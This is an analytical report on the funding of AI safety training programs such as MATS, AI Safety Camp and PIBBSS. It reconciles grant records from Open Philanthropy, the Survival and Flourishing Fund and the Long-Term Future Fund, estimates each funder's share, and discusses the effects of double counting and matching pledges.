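When a funder gives to an intermediary and the intermediary gives to a program, two databases may list the same dollars. According to Clerkin, Candid's researchers avoid counting them twice by removing grants to any organization that also appears as a grantmaker in the data. This works well for a community foundation that passes on most of what it receives. But BlueDot now makes grants too, so the rule would remove everything Coefficient gave it, including money for courses. It is better to subtract only what the organization passed on.

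Manifund's digest of funders has some overlap of this kind. For instance, Coefficient's total includes grants to BlueDot, which also has its own row. Manifund judges that the repeats don't change the overall picture, which is reasonable when the largest totals are hundreds of millions of dollars. But for a camp with a budget of $300,000, counting one grant twice could greatly change a funder's calculated share.

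Grants made through Lightcone Commons could be double-counted in a less obvious way. It invites some people to make immediate grants, then reimburses them from the next round's first allocation to the same project. If a project received $50,000 early and was allocated $150,000 in the round, its total would be $150,000, not $200,000, because $50,000 of the allocation would repay the early grant.

Double counting can also occur in a table of shares. For example, a table might list A at its look-through share of 70%, the pooled fund at 20%, the fiscal sponsor at 10% and the unnamed donors at 20%. These shares add up to 120%, because A's 70% already includes half of the pooled fund's grant and all of the fiscal sponsor's. The table has to list either the organizations that made the payments or the donors behind them, not both.

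### Why the answer is a range

The 50% and 70% figures in the invented example use different definitions of A's support, so both can be right. Better records could close only the gap between 70% and 90%, which comes from missing information.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that between $28.2 million and $30.6 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI. The lower figure covers organizations that clearly work mainly on AI. The higher figure adds the full awards of organizations that do some AI work alongside other work. The best guess is the midpoint, $29.4 million, which differs from either end by only $1.2 million.

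A midpoint is harder to defend when the range comes from unnamed donors. For the invented program, the midpoint would be 80%, which assumes that A gave half of the untraced $200,000, and nothing in the example supports that. It is better to report the look-through share as the amount the records support and the upper bound as the most they allow.

The upper bound can sometimes be lowered without identifying more donors. Course fees and bank interest are income but not untraced donations, so they don't belong in U. If the program's accounts show that no unnamed donor gave more than $5,000, those donors don't include a funder that never makes grants that small.

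### Grants to participants

Some of the money that supports a training program never enters its accounts. MATS fellows could apply for an extension to continue their research after the main program. Selection depended partly on their "securing independent funding", generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. Of 50 applicants, 36 were accepted. If the funder paid the researchers directly, the money would not appear in MATS's income, even though the extension relied on it.

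Whether to include such grants depends on what they paid for. A stipend for taking part in the program is part of the program's cost, even if the funder sends the money straight to the participant. The case for including a grant for follow-on research is more doubtful, since the participant might have won one without the program.

If these grants count, they have to be added to both the funder's support and the budget. Suppose A also gave ten of the invented program's participants $20,000 each. A's direct support would rise to $700,000 and the wider budget to $1.2 million, so its direct share would go from 50% to 58%. Adding the $200,000 only to A's support would give 70%, which happens to match the look-through share but measures something else. It is clearest to give the program's own figure and the wider one separately.

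### Earlier tallies of the whole field

The best-known earlier estimates cover AI safety as a whole. Stephen McAleese's overview, with figures up to 2024, adds up the main funders' grants by year. Open Philanthropy had given money to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), so McAleese counted those grants only in the LTFF's total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total includes Lightspeed Grants, a smaller program funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn.

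This prevents double counting in the field's total. But it credits money to the last grantmaker in the chain, so Open Philanthropy's figure leaves out what it gave through the LTFF, which a look-through share would include.

McAleese's chart also counts multi-year awards in the year they were decided. An $11 million award to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research center, was meant to last five years but is counted entirely in 2021. For the FTX Future Fund, McAleese included only awards up to August 2022, because the bankruptcy meant later ones might have to be returned. He warned that the total could still be too high if the fund hadn't paid all the awards he counted.

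McAleese did not calculate a separate total for training. The overview's percentages can't be used as a funder's share of a program's budget, because a funder could supply most of the field's money and still give a particular bootcamp nothing.

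## Who has paid for MATS?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has paid for most of MATS. It awarded a total of about $43.6 million for the program from November 2021 to May 2025. In 2025, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures together gave 96% of the cash that MATS reported receiving.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists the dates and amounts of the gifts MATS has received since the start of 2024, so readers can check these figures unusually closely. For earlier years, the evidence comes mostly from the funders' own grant records.

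### Open Philanthropy's awards

MATS started as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and at first was not a separate legal entity. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was its fiscal sponsor until 2024. AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, helped run the program, and Conjecture, an AI company in London, hosted fellows there. Open Philanthropy sent money for MATS to BERI, AI Safety Support and Conjecture. It started paying MATS directly only in 2024, when MATS Research became an independent charity.

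| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | BERI | $195,000 | First cohort |
| April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension of a cohort that began in Berkeley |
| November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort |
| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension of the third cohort |
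| June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | Fourth cohort |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort |
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | The program, with no cohort named |
| Late 2023 (estimated) | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
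| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and scholars |
| December 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 |
| March 2025 | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 |
| May 2025 | MATS Research | $23,648,000 | Two years of support |
| Total | | $43,637,311 | |

The next table groups the same awards by recipient and year, in millions of dollars.

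| Recipient | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | – | – | – | 4.04 | 25.97 | 30.01 |
| AI Safety Support | – | 1.54 | 1.97 | 3.09 | – | 6.60 |
| BERI | 0.20 | 3.06 | 3.07 | – | – | 6.32 |
| Conjecture | – | 0.46 | 0.25 | – | – | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.20 | 5.05 | 5.29 | 7.13 | 25.97 | 43.64 |

A search of the recipient field for "MATS Research" finds only four of the sixteen awards, and none from before June 2024. Those four make up 69% of the money, mainly because they include the two-year award. Of the $20.0 million that Open Philanthropy awarded before the two-year award, the search finds 32%.

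Searching the titles for "MATS" works better but misses Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*, which spells out the program's name. That grant was for $2,047,268, more than half of what Open Philanthropy gave the third cohort. The rest came through Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* and a smaller award to Conjecture.

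Two Open Philanthropy grants for MATS are easy to overlook because they went to Conjecture, a company that mostly did other things. *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* paid for office space and operations support, and *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* supported another London stay a few months later. Together they add $702,380 to MATS's funding.

Searching under one recipient can also understate the funding for a single cohort. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* lists $428,942 for the fourth cohort. It mentions a separate grant to AI Safety Support but not the amount, which was almost three times as much. Future awards may also appear under MATS Research UK Ltd, a British company whose only member is the American charity.

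### Where the entries disagree

Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* lists that larger grant as $1,207,840 in the amount field and $1,240,840 in the description. Open Philanthropy's description also has the higher figure, which the tables above use. AI Safety Support may have returned the $33,000 difference, or it may be a typing error. It is less than a tenth of a percent of the total.

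A bigger problem is that the records disagree about who received the March 2025 award. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists AI Safety Support in its title and description but MATS Research in its organization field. Open Philanthropy's title and description both list MATS Research. The tables follow Open Philanthropy, but if the $2.3 million went to AI Safety Support, it would not appear in MATS's list of gifts.

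The tables date the second cohort's award to April 2022, the month given in Open Philanthropy's later entries, instead of June. Open Philanthropy describes the winter 2023–24 award to AI Safety Support as following support from June 2023, but gives no date for it. The award was probably made in late 2023, given the cohort it paid for and later references to "November 2023 support".

Good Ventures also notes a change to the second cohort's amount in January 2023, without giving the earlier figure.

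### The gifts that MATS reports

MATS's own list shows payments rather than awards. The table leaves out donated compute credits. It also puts a $584,000 payment from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, under the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for reasons explained below.

| Source of cash | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
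| BERI | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $584,000 | $289,000 |
| The Foresight Institute | $70,000 | – |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | – | $68,294 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $44,000 | – |
| Schwab Charitable | – | $50,000 |
| Manifund | $8,365 | $10,400 |
| Tanmay Khattar | – | $12,000 |
| Total | $6,248,394 | $20,891,404 |

The top row accounts for 95.8% of the 2025 total, BERI for 2.2%, SFF for 1.4%, and all other donors together for 0.7%.

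The 95.8% share is for Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures combined. Combining them is reasonable because the Good Ventures Foundation pays grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Only $4.6 million of the 2025 money came from the foundation under its own name. Another $11.8 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.6 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, both of which hold donor-advised funds. Counting only the payments made in Good Ventures' own name would give a share of 22%.

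Some of the 95.8% may have come from donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving also directs other donors' money, and MATS's list doesn't show whose money funded each payment.

MATS's site has no full tax return that could be used to check whether the list is complete. The only return there is a Form 990-N for 2023, a brief electronic notice that very small charities file, which doesn't break down income or spending. MATS took in far too much in 2024 to file another 990-N, so a full return for that year should show whether the $6.2 million is right.

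The funders' records are a partial check on MATS's own figures. Open Philanthropy's two awards to MATS Research in 2024 total $4,042,029, exactly what MATS reports receiving from it that year.

### Open Philanthropy's share in 2024

On MATS's list, Open Philanthropy's direct share is 65% for 2024, well below the 2025 figure. Most of the difference comes from BERI, which paid MATS $1.5 million in the first half of 2024. It sent $1,000 on January 29, probably as a test, then $499,000 on February 2 and $500,000 in each of May and June.

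These payments look like BERI handing over money it had been holding for MATS as fiscal sponsor. Much of that money probably came from Open Philanthropy, which had awarded BERI $2,641,368 for the program two months before the first payment, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*. That award was larger than the $1.5 million BERI passed on. But BERI also had a winter cohort to pay for, and other donors had supported MATS before it became independent, so some of the $1.5 million may have been theirs.

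MATS's list also leaves out money that went to AI Safety Support. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS told applicants that they would receive a $12,000 stipend from AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy awarded AI Safety Support $2,381,609 for the sixth and seventh cohorts, enough for 198 stipends of that size, so the money may well have gone mainly to stipends.

The table shows how much these choices change Open Philanthropy's share.

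| Money counted as Open Philanthropy's | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payments, including Good Ventures' | 65% | 96% |
| Direct payments and everything from BERI | 89% | 98% |
| Both of those and awards to AI Safety Support | 92% | 98% |

The bottom row adds the awards to both MATS's income and Open Philanthropy's support. The 2024 awards are the $2,381,609 for the two cohorts and the $709,567 in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*. For 2025, the row is calculated on the assumption that AI Safety Support received the disputed $2.3 million.

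The 92% is less exact than the other 2024 figures because it combines payments to MATS with awards to AI Safety Support. Some of the October award, for example, may not have arrived until 2025. The share would still be 92% without the extension award.

Open Philanthropy's share for 2024 is probably closer to 89% than to 65%. The lower figure counts BERI as an independent donor, although BERI had been holding MATS's money. If none of BERI's payments came from Open Philanthropy but the awards to AI Safety Support are included, the share is 76%.

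Combining 2024 and 2025 avoids some timing problems. MATS reported $27.1 million in cash gifts over the two years. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures paid 89% of it directly, or 96% with BERI's payments included.

### Matching awards to payments

Some of the payments on MATS's list match Open Philanthropy's awards exactly, while others match nothing in the table of sixteen.

| Payment to MATS | Amount | Matching award |
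|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2024 | $3,000,000 | Part of the $3,382,029 award of June 2024 |
| November 15, 2024 | $382,029 | The rest of that award |
| December 30, 2024 | $660,000 | The December 2024 award |
| May 6, 2025 | $1,520,150 | None |
| May 7, 2025 | $3,038,300 | None |
| July 23, 2025 | $11,823,980 | Half of the $23,648,000 award, less $20 |
| September 12, 2025 | $3,629,280 | None |

Open Philanthropy described the June 2024 award of $3,382,029 as two grants, and the two payments to MATS add up to exactly that amount. Because MATS received the full amount itself, the award was not a duplicate of the similarly titled $2,381,609 award to AI Safety Support from the month before.

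The second payment came five months after the award date. Open Philanthropy may have approved the smaller grant later and added it to the existing entry, as it did with other grants. The December payment arrived in the same month as its award, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*.

The July 2025 payment is $20 less than half the two-year award. A bank charge would explain the difference, and the even split suggests one payment for each year. If so, the other half was due in 2026.

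The three payments with no matching award total $8.2 million, or 41% of what Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures paid MATS in 2025. None equals the March 2025 award of $2,321,550. That award was a pair of grants, so one of the payments might include part of it, or all of it might have gone to AI Safety Support. If the sender or a bank deducted $20 from the September payment too, the original amount would be a round $3,629,300, so an award of that size is worth looking for.

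These payments could mean the $43.6 million total is too low. If all three came from awards outside the sixteen, Open Philanthropy's support for MATS was about $51.8 million. If they included the whole March award, it was about $49.5 million. They could also have been advances on the second half of the two-year award, in which case $43.6 million is still right. The neat half-payment in July makes advances less likely, but only the missing entries or a note from MATS could rule them out.

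### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

MATS's list for 2024 doesn't mention the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supported MATS that year. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $639,000 for MATS from Jaan Tallinn. This included an earlier Speculation Grant of $55,000, which SFF subtracts from the final recommendation, leaving $584,000 to pay. On December 27, 2024, MATS received exactly $584,000 from Founders Pledge.

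The amount and timing both match, so this was very likely Tallinn's money. SFF's entry names MATS Research itself as the receiving charity, so Founders Pledge was presumably handling the gift for the donor. The payment was 9% of MATS's cash gifts for 2024. Someone using only MATS's list would credit Founders Pledge and conclude that SFF had paid nothing.

The list has no payment matching the $55,000 for either year. That sum may have gone through BERI or another organization that was handling MATS's money.

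The 2025 money is simpler to trace because MATS names the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as the source. SFF recommended $289,000, and MATS reports receiving that amount in July through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. SFF's figure includes a $95,000 Speculation Grant, so either SFF paid both parts together or MATS reported two payments as one. None of the money was a matching pledge.

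SFF's support for MATS fell by more than half between the two rounds, while the total it recommended to all organizations rose from $19.0 million to $34.3 million. Its records also suggest that only some of its evaluators wanted to fund MATS. In both years, the main panel, which had six of the twelve evaluators, recommended all of SFF's money for MATS. The two smaller panels, on fairness and freedom, recommended nothing for MATS.

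SFF also allocates some money using a simulated "mean" evaluator, which is the average of all twelve evaluators' estimates. None of this money went to MATS in either year. Perhaps some evaluators thought MATS didn't need their money because it had so much from Open Philanthropy, but SFF doesn't publish their reasons.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and smaller donors

The Long-Term Future Fund granted $316,000 for MATS in June 2022, when it was an eight-week program. Open Philanthropy awarded $5.05 million for MATS that year, so the fund supplied about 6% of their combined total. Open Philanthropy also provided about 45% of the fund's 2022 income, according to Bergal and colleagues. If the fund mixed all its donors' money, about $142,000 of its MATS grant came from Open Philanthropy and $174,000 from other donors.

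A grant that small could still have mattered more than its share suggests. MATS had run only one cohort at the time, and $316,000 was more than Open Philanthropy had given for that cohort. But it is hard to say whether MATS would have managed without the grant, because Open Philanthropy was already paying about $1 million for the second cohort.

The other identifiable gifts since 2024 are small. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, gave MATS $70,000 in 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems and people, gave $68,294 in January 2025. MATS doesn't report how many scholars that money supported, but it would pay for between one and two at the price MATS later quoted for an additional place.

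Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable gave a combined $94,000 over the two years. Both mainly manage donor-advised funds, so the original donors are unknown. Manifund passed on $18,765, which could have come from several people using its platform. Open Philanthropy's share for 2025 would still round to 98% even if it had originally supplied every dollar that came from Schwab, Manifund and BERI that year.

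### What a fellow costs

When Ryan Kidd asked for donations on behalf of MATS for its 2026 programs, he described it as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but wanted money to expand. MATS was then taking 100 fellows twice a year, and Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

The $40,800 is plausible given what MATS offers fellows. Its ten-week autumn 2026 program offered a stipend of $5,000 a month (about $11,500 in total), a compute budget of $8,000 a month (about $18,400 in total), and housing, meals and travel. If fellows use their full compute budget, that leaves nearly $11,000 of the $40,800 for housing, meals and travel, and little or nothing for staff and offices. The actual split could differ, since fellows may not use all their compute budget and companies donate some compute.

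The average cost per person should be higher than the cost of one more place, because it also covers staff and offices, and the awards roughly fit this. Open Philanthropy awarded MATS $20.0 million before the two-year grant, and MATS had 446 alumni after three and a half years, which comes to about $45,000 per person. If the two unmatched payments of May 2025 paid for a cohort counted in the 446, the figure rises to about $55,000. Neither figure includes money from other funders, so the full average was somewhat higher.

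For 2025, MATS reported $20.9 million in cash gifts, far more than the $8.2 million that 200 fellows would cost at $40,800 each. Open Philanthropy's payments were 245% of that estimated cost, which shows only that the estimate leaves out a lot of spending or that MATS was receiving money for later years.

Both are likely. Half of the two-year award would pay for 200 additional places at Kidd's price and leave $3.7 million for staff, offices and other shared costs. A price per place also may not fully cover MATS's research costs. Open Philanthropy awarded $2.98 million for research expenses in the winter 2024–25 cohort alone, or about $30,000 per fellow for a cohort of 100, separately from its awards for running the program. Some of the July payment probably paid for fellows in 2026, because it arrived mid-year.

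The cost per fellow also roughly shows how much MATS depends on its main funder. Funders other than Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave MATS a total of $879,694 in 2025. At $40,800 per fellow, that would cover 21 of the 200 places MATS was offering and leave almost nothing for staff or an office. Without BERI's payment, which may also have been Open Philanthropy's money, it would cover ten.

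MATS needed more money for 2026 because Kidd wanted to expand the summer and winter cohorts to 120 fellows each, add an autumn cohort and start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. The autumn cohort went ahead, and MATS moved permanently to three cohorts a year. If the autumn cohort had 100 fellows, the year's 340 places would cost $13.9 million at Kidd's price per fellow, excluding staff, offices and the residency. The second half of Open Philanthropy's award would fall about $2 million short of that.

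MATS could have made up the difference from its 2025 income or from new gifts, but its donation list doesn't yet show which. The only 2026 entry is a compute credit from March, and even the second half of the two-year award is missing, so the list is probably out of date.

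## Who has paid for AI Safety Camp, ARENA and the smaller technical programs?

Like MATS, AI Safety Camp and most of the other small programs have relied on one or two funders at a time, but their main funder was often not Open Philanthropy. The camp's known funding came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Few small programs publish a budget, so for most of them we can say how much a funder gave but not what share of the budget it covered.

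### AI Safety Camp's grants

AI Safety Camp has run since 2018, and 251 people took part in its first eight editions. The table shows its known awards from 2021 onward. The amounts for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) come from the fund's own list.

| Date | Funder | Grantee or receiving charity | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | LTFF | AI Safety Camp | $85,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | SFF (Jaan Tallinn) | Rethink Charity | $130,000 |
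| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | AI Safety Camp | $290,000 |
| December 2022 | LTFF | Remmelt Ellen | $72,500 |
| 2025 | SFF (Tallinn) | Ashgro | $200,000, of which $110,000 is a matching pledge |
| September 2026 | SFF (Tallinn) | Ashgro | $118,000, of which $28,000 is a matching pledge |
| September 2026 | SFF (Dustin Moskovitz) | Ashgro | $137,000 |
| Total | | | $1,032,500 |

SFF gave 57% of the money in the camp's known awards, the FTX Future Fund 28% and the LTFF 15%. Tallinn's part of the SFF money is 43% of the total and Moskovitz's is 13%, so no donor gave as much as half. These percentages leave out small donors and are not shares of the camp's budget. The camp rarely had several funders at once. It won awards from two funders in 2021 and two in 2022, and no new award is on record after that until 2025.

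The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) names AI Safety Camp as the grantee of the fund's 2021 grant for an online and in-person camp. Bergal and colleagues list the fund's December 2022 grant under Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organizers, so a search for the camp's name would miss it. That grant paid for participants' stipends in the 2023 edition.

Open Philanthropy probably supplied part of that second grant. It provided 45% of the LTFF's 2022 funding, which would make its share of the $72,500 about $33,000. Tallinn's $675,000 gift to the LTFF came too late to pay for the camp's 2021 grant. When the LTFF reported that grant, it was still waiting to hear whether it would receive funding from SFF.

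The FTX award was the camp's largest from any single donor. Longterm Wiki lists a grant to "partially support" salaries at the camp, probably the same one. After FTX collapsed, the organizers set aside $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate asked for money back.

The LTFF also paid people to continue projects they had started at the camp. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it made three grants, worth $34,000 in total, whose descriptions mention the camp. A fourth grant, for $125,000, went to Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin to study why neural networks develop separate modules. Its description doesn't mention the camp, but Bushnaq has said that the work grew out of their camp project. He received another $72,560 in January 2023, apparently to continue the same work.

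Those five grants total $231,560, more than three times what the LTFF gave the camp itself in the same period. They funded follow-on research, so they don't count as camp income, but they suggest that the fund's managers often liked the work that came out of the camp, even when they were less willing to fund the next edition.

### What a camp costs

The organizers published two possible budgets for the tenth edition when they asked the public for money.

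| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' pay | $56,000 (two people for four months) | $126,000 (three people for six months) |
| Participants' stipends | None | $185,000 |
| Software and other costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

Each organizer gets $7,000 a month in both versions. In the cheaper one, the organizers help teams get started but don't support them through their projects or evaluate the results. The normal version budgets $1,500 for each of 40 team leaders and $1,000 for each of 120 team members. That adds up to $180,000, which is $5,000 less than the stipend line, so the line is either too high or includes something the organizers didn't mention.

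With 160 participants, the normal version of the camp costs just under $2,000 per person. That is about a twentieth of what it costs MATS to add one fellow, though the two programs offer very different things. In 2025, MATS received enough cash to pay for 66 camps at the higher budget.

### The appeal for money

In June 2023 the organizers froze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator left. At $7,000 a month each, those salaries come to $252,000, almost exactly what the organizers had set aside for the FTX bankruptcy, so the frozen salaries and the FTX reserve are probably the same money.

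Ellen and his co-organizer, Linda Linsefors, decided to run the ninth edition as volunteers. About 150 people took part in 2024. The organizers had $99,000 left from SFF, but they could use it only for stipends. They had no money for salaries or a tenth edition. They told potential donors that without new money they would put the camp on hold indefinitely.

It isn't clear which SFF award the $99,000 came from. SFF lists only one award to the camp from before 2024, a $130,000 general support grant from 2021, which the camp could have spent on salaries. Either the organizers had agreed to a restriction that the list doesn't show, or the money came from an unlisted grant.

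The camp ran short of money when the LTFF was short too. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund had $992,871 in reserve on July 3, 2023, after spending about $1 million a month that spring. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023. The managers had already raised their standard for funding at the end of 2022, and they then put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that still met it. A program they had doubts about therefore had little chance of getting a grant.

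The camp's latest applications to the LTFF and SFF seem to have depended on the same person's judgment. According to the organizers, he assessed both and was too busy to explain his view fully, but guessed that he wasn't very interested in most of the projects the camp had found leaders for. He was also not very interested in the part of the camp that Ellen ran, which supported projects on restricting AI development. This is a secondhand account of one person's guess, and neither fund published its reasons.

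The organizers replied that backing unfashionable ideas was the purpose of the camp. They looked for promising people outside the main hubs of the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and let them lead teams without taking up established researchers' time. They also admitted that they had spent little time explaining their views to funders.

Much of the disagreement was about how selective a training program should be. The organizers thought a program that cost little could try many people and ideas. A funder could reasonably worry that weak projects would waste participants' time. That worry had some basis in the ninth edition, when the organizers, working unpaid, rejected only a third of the proposals on restricting AI and a fifth of the rest. They said they would have liked to examine the plans more closely.

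The organizers' best evidence was their alumni. Six worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and two of them had co-founded it. Bushnaq, who also worked there, said the camp had brought him into the field and he knew of no other formal program that could have done so. His case is persuasive because he could describe his alternatives at the time. The wider list of successful alumni is harder to interpret, since some of them would have entered the field anyway. The organizers had commissioned Arb Research, an outside consultancy, to evaluate this.

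Several readers asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't funding the camp. Ellen answered that the camp had never applied for a regular grant, because the funder's programs were for university courses or for people selected as highly talented, and the camp fit neither. In early 2023 the camp did send Open Philanthropy a short application to replace its FTX money, but didn't get the money. Ellen had also heard that another organization had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, which he and Linsefors weren't prepared to do. He had publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for supporting companies that build advanced AI, and he thought this might have counted against the camp.

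Only the failed application reflects a decision by Open Philanthropy. Ellen had heard the story about the other organization secondhand, and his worry about the criticism was a guess. The simplest explanation for the lack of a regular grant is that the camp hadn't asked for one. By the time of that exchange, Linsefors was preparing an application to an Open Philanthropy program with broader criteria.

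The appeal raised just enough for the low-cost version of the camp's tenth edition, and the organizers still received no pay for the ninth. SFF's 2024 list doesn't include the camp, so donors to the appeal probably covered most of the tenth edition's $58,000 budget. The camp might have closed without these donors, who don't appear in the four main funders' databases.

### How matching pledges change the camp's share

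The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp in 2025. That year it introduced matching pledges, partly to make the organizations it supports less dependent on it. Applicants could ask to receive some or all of their money as a pledge, which gave them a boost in SFF's calculations. Tallinn would match what they raised from others, up to the amount of the pledge, at a rate such as $0.50, $1 or $3 for each outside dollar.

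The camp was certain of only $90,000, including an earlier Speculation Grant of $20,000, and had to find new donors to claim the other $110,000. SFF's announcement doesn't list each organization's rate, so the table uses each of the three example rates. The table also includes PIBBSS, a research fellowship that SFF funded mostly through a pledge in the same round. The shares are for a program that raises just enough to claim its whole pledge and has no other income.

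| Tallinn's payment per outside dollar | Camp must raise | SFF's share of the camp's income | PIBBSS must raise | SFF's share of PIBBSS's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $220,000 | 48% | $1,988,000 | 34% |
| $1 | $110,000 | 65% | $994,000 | 50% |
| $3 | $36,667 | 85% | $331,333 | 75% |

If the camp raised nothing, SFF's $90,000 would be all of its income. At the one-to-one rate, the camp would end up with $310,000, almost exactly its normal budget. A program depends less on SFF the more it raises elsewhere, but the award alone doesn't show whether its fundraising succeeded.

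In 2026, SFF recommended $255,000 for the camp, including a $28,000 matching pledge. The guaranteed $227,000 would cover 73% of the normal budget the organizers published for the tenth edition, and is nearly four times the budget for the cheap version. If the camp raised just enough to claim the whole pledge, SFF's two donors would supply between 82% and 96% of its income at the same three matching rates.

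Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, gave $137,000, the largest part of the camp's 2026 money. The grant came three years after Open Philanthropy had turned the camp down, but through evaluators SFF had chosen. This makes it less likely that Ellen's public criticism had permanently ended any chance of getting Moskovitz's money.

All $200,000 that the camp received from SFF in 2025 came through the Freedom Track, a panel of three evaluators. The six evaluators on the main panel recommended nothing for the camp. PIBBSS got 99% of its 2025 award through the same three people. SFF changes its evaluators regularly, so a small program could lose its funding there even if Tallinn's own priorities stayed the same.

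### PIBBSS

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, runs a fellowship for researchers from fields such as biology, physics and philosophy who want to apply their knowledge to AI safety. Its old name stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems.

| Date | Funder | Grantee or receiving charity | Guaranteed | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | LTFF | Nora Ammann | $180,200 | – |
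| March 2023 | LTFF | Nora Ammann | $100,000 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | SFF (Tallinn) | Epistea | $186,000 | – |
| 2025 | SFF (Tallinn) | Principles of Intelligence | $20,000 | $994,000 |
| September 2026 | SFF (Tallinn) | Principles of Intelligence | $82,000 | $482,000 |
| Total | | | $568,200 | $1,476,000 |

PIBBSS may have received between $568,200 and just over $2 million of this. SFF would have provided 51% of the lower figure and 86% of the higher one. These percentages are not shares of PIBBSS's budget, because claiming the pledges would also bring in other donors' money.

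The 2025 award is the most extreme case. It totals $1,014,000, five times the camp's, but PIBBSS could count on only $20,000, which it had already been awarded as a Speculation Grant. The rest depended on how much money PIBBSS could raise. An organization with wealthy supporters could double or triple its income with such a pledge, while one without them might get almost nothing. SFF's public list doesn't show how much PIBBSS claimed.

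The LTFF's $100,000 in 2023 was for six additional fellows, which suggests a rough cost of $16,700 each. Its 2022 grant also paid for more fellows than PIBBSS had planned, as well as for a local residency. At the 2023 cost per fellow, the guaranteed money in SFF's 2026 award would pay for about five fellows. But the award is general support and Principles of Intelligence has other activities, so the fellowship may not have received all of that money.

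Adding up all the recommendations for Principles of Intelligence in SFF's 2026 list would overstate PIBBSS's funding, because the charity also receives money for Iliad, which supports mathematical research on AI alignment, and for *The Alignment Journal*. SFF recommended $179,000 for Iliad and $170,000 for the journal, including pledges. Adding these to the $564,000 for PIBBSS would give $913,000, which is 62% too high.

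### ARENA and SPAR

ARENA's largest known award is $1.04 million from Open Philanthropy in January 2025. ARENA doesn't appear on SFF's list. It has no public budget, so it's unclear whether Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of ARENA's work in the period the award covers or only half of it.

The award also doesn't show who paid for ARENA's first years. The bootcamp was running by 2023, when the LTFF's managers noted that an applicant, Joseph Bloom, had been among its top three participants. The fund gave Bloom $50,000 for six months of research on how a type of neural network makes decisions. Like Bushnaq's grants, this one supported a graduate rather than the program.

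SPAR is a part-time online program that matches students and professionals with research mentors. It is part of Kairos, whose $50 million from Coefficient Giving also funds other work, so SPAR's portion could be small. SPAR has no separate public budget, and knowing Coefficient's exact share of Kairos's funding would not show how much of SPAR's cost it covers. But if Kairos lost that grant, SPAR would presumably be harmed along with the rest of the organization.

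### Programs with few recorded grants

Apart Research runs short research competitions and a fellowship for people who do well in them. SFF recommended $294,000 for Apart in 2024, with Ashgro as the receiving charity, and lists no later award to it. The money was general support for Apart, which does research as well as training. The share that went to the competitions isn't public.

Pivotal, a research fellowship in London, appears to have grown out of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI). If so, the LTFF was an early supporter. It gave Naomi Nederlof $34,064 in 2021 for a six-week summer program for Swiss students, and $134,532 in May 2022 for stipends at CHERI's summer residence, a total of $168,596. But the Swiss summer program covered global catastrophic risks in general, not just AI.

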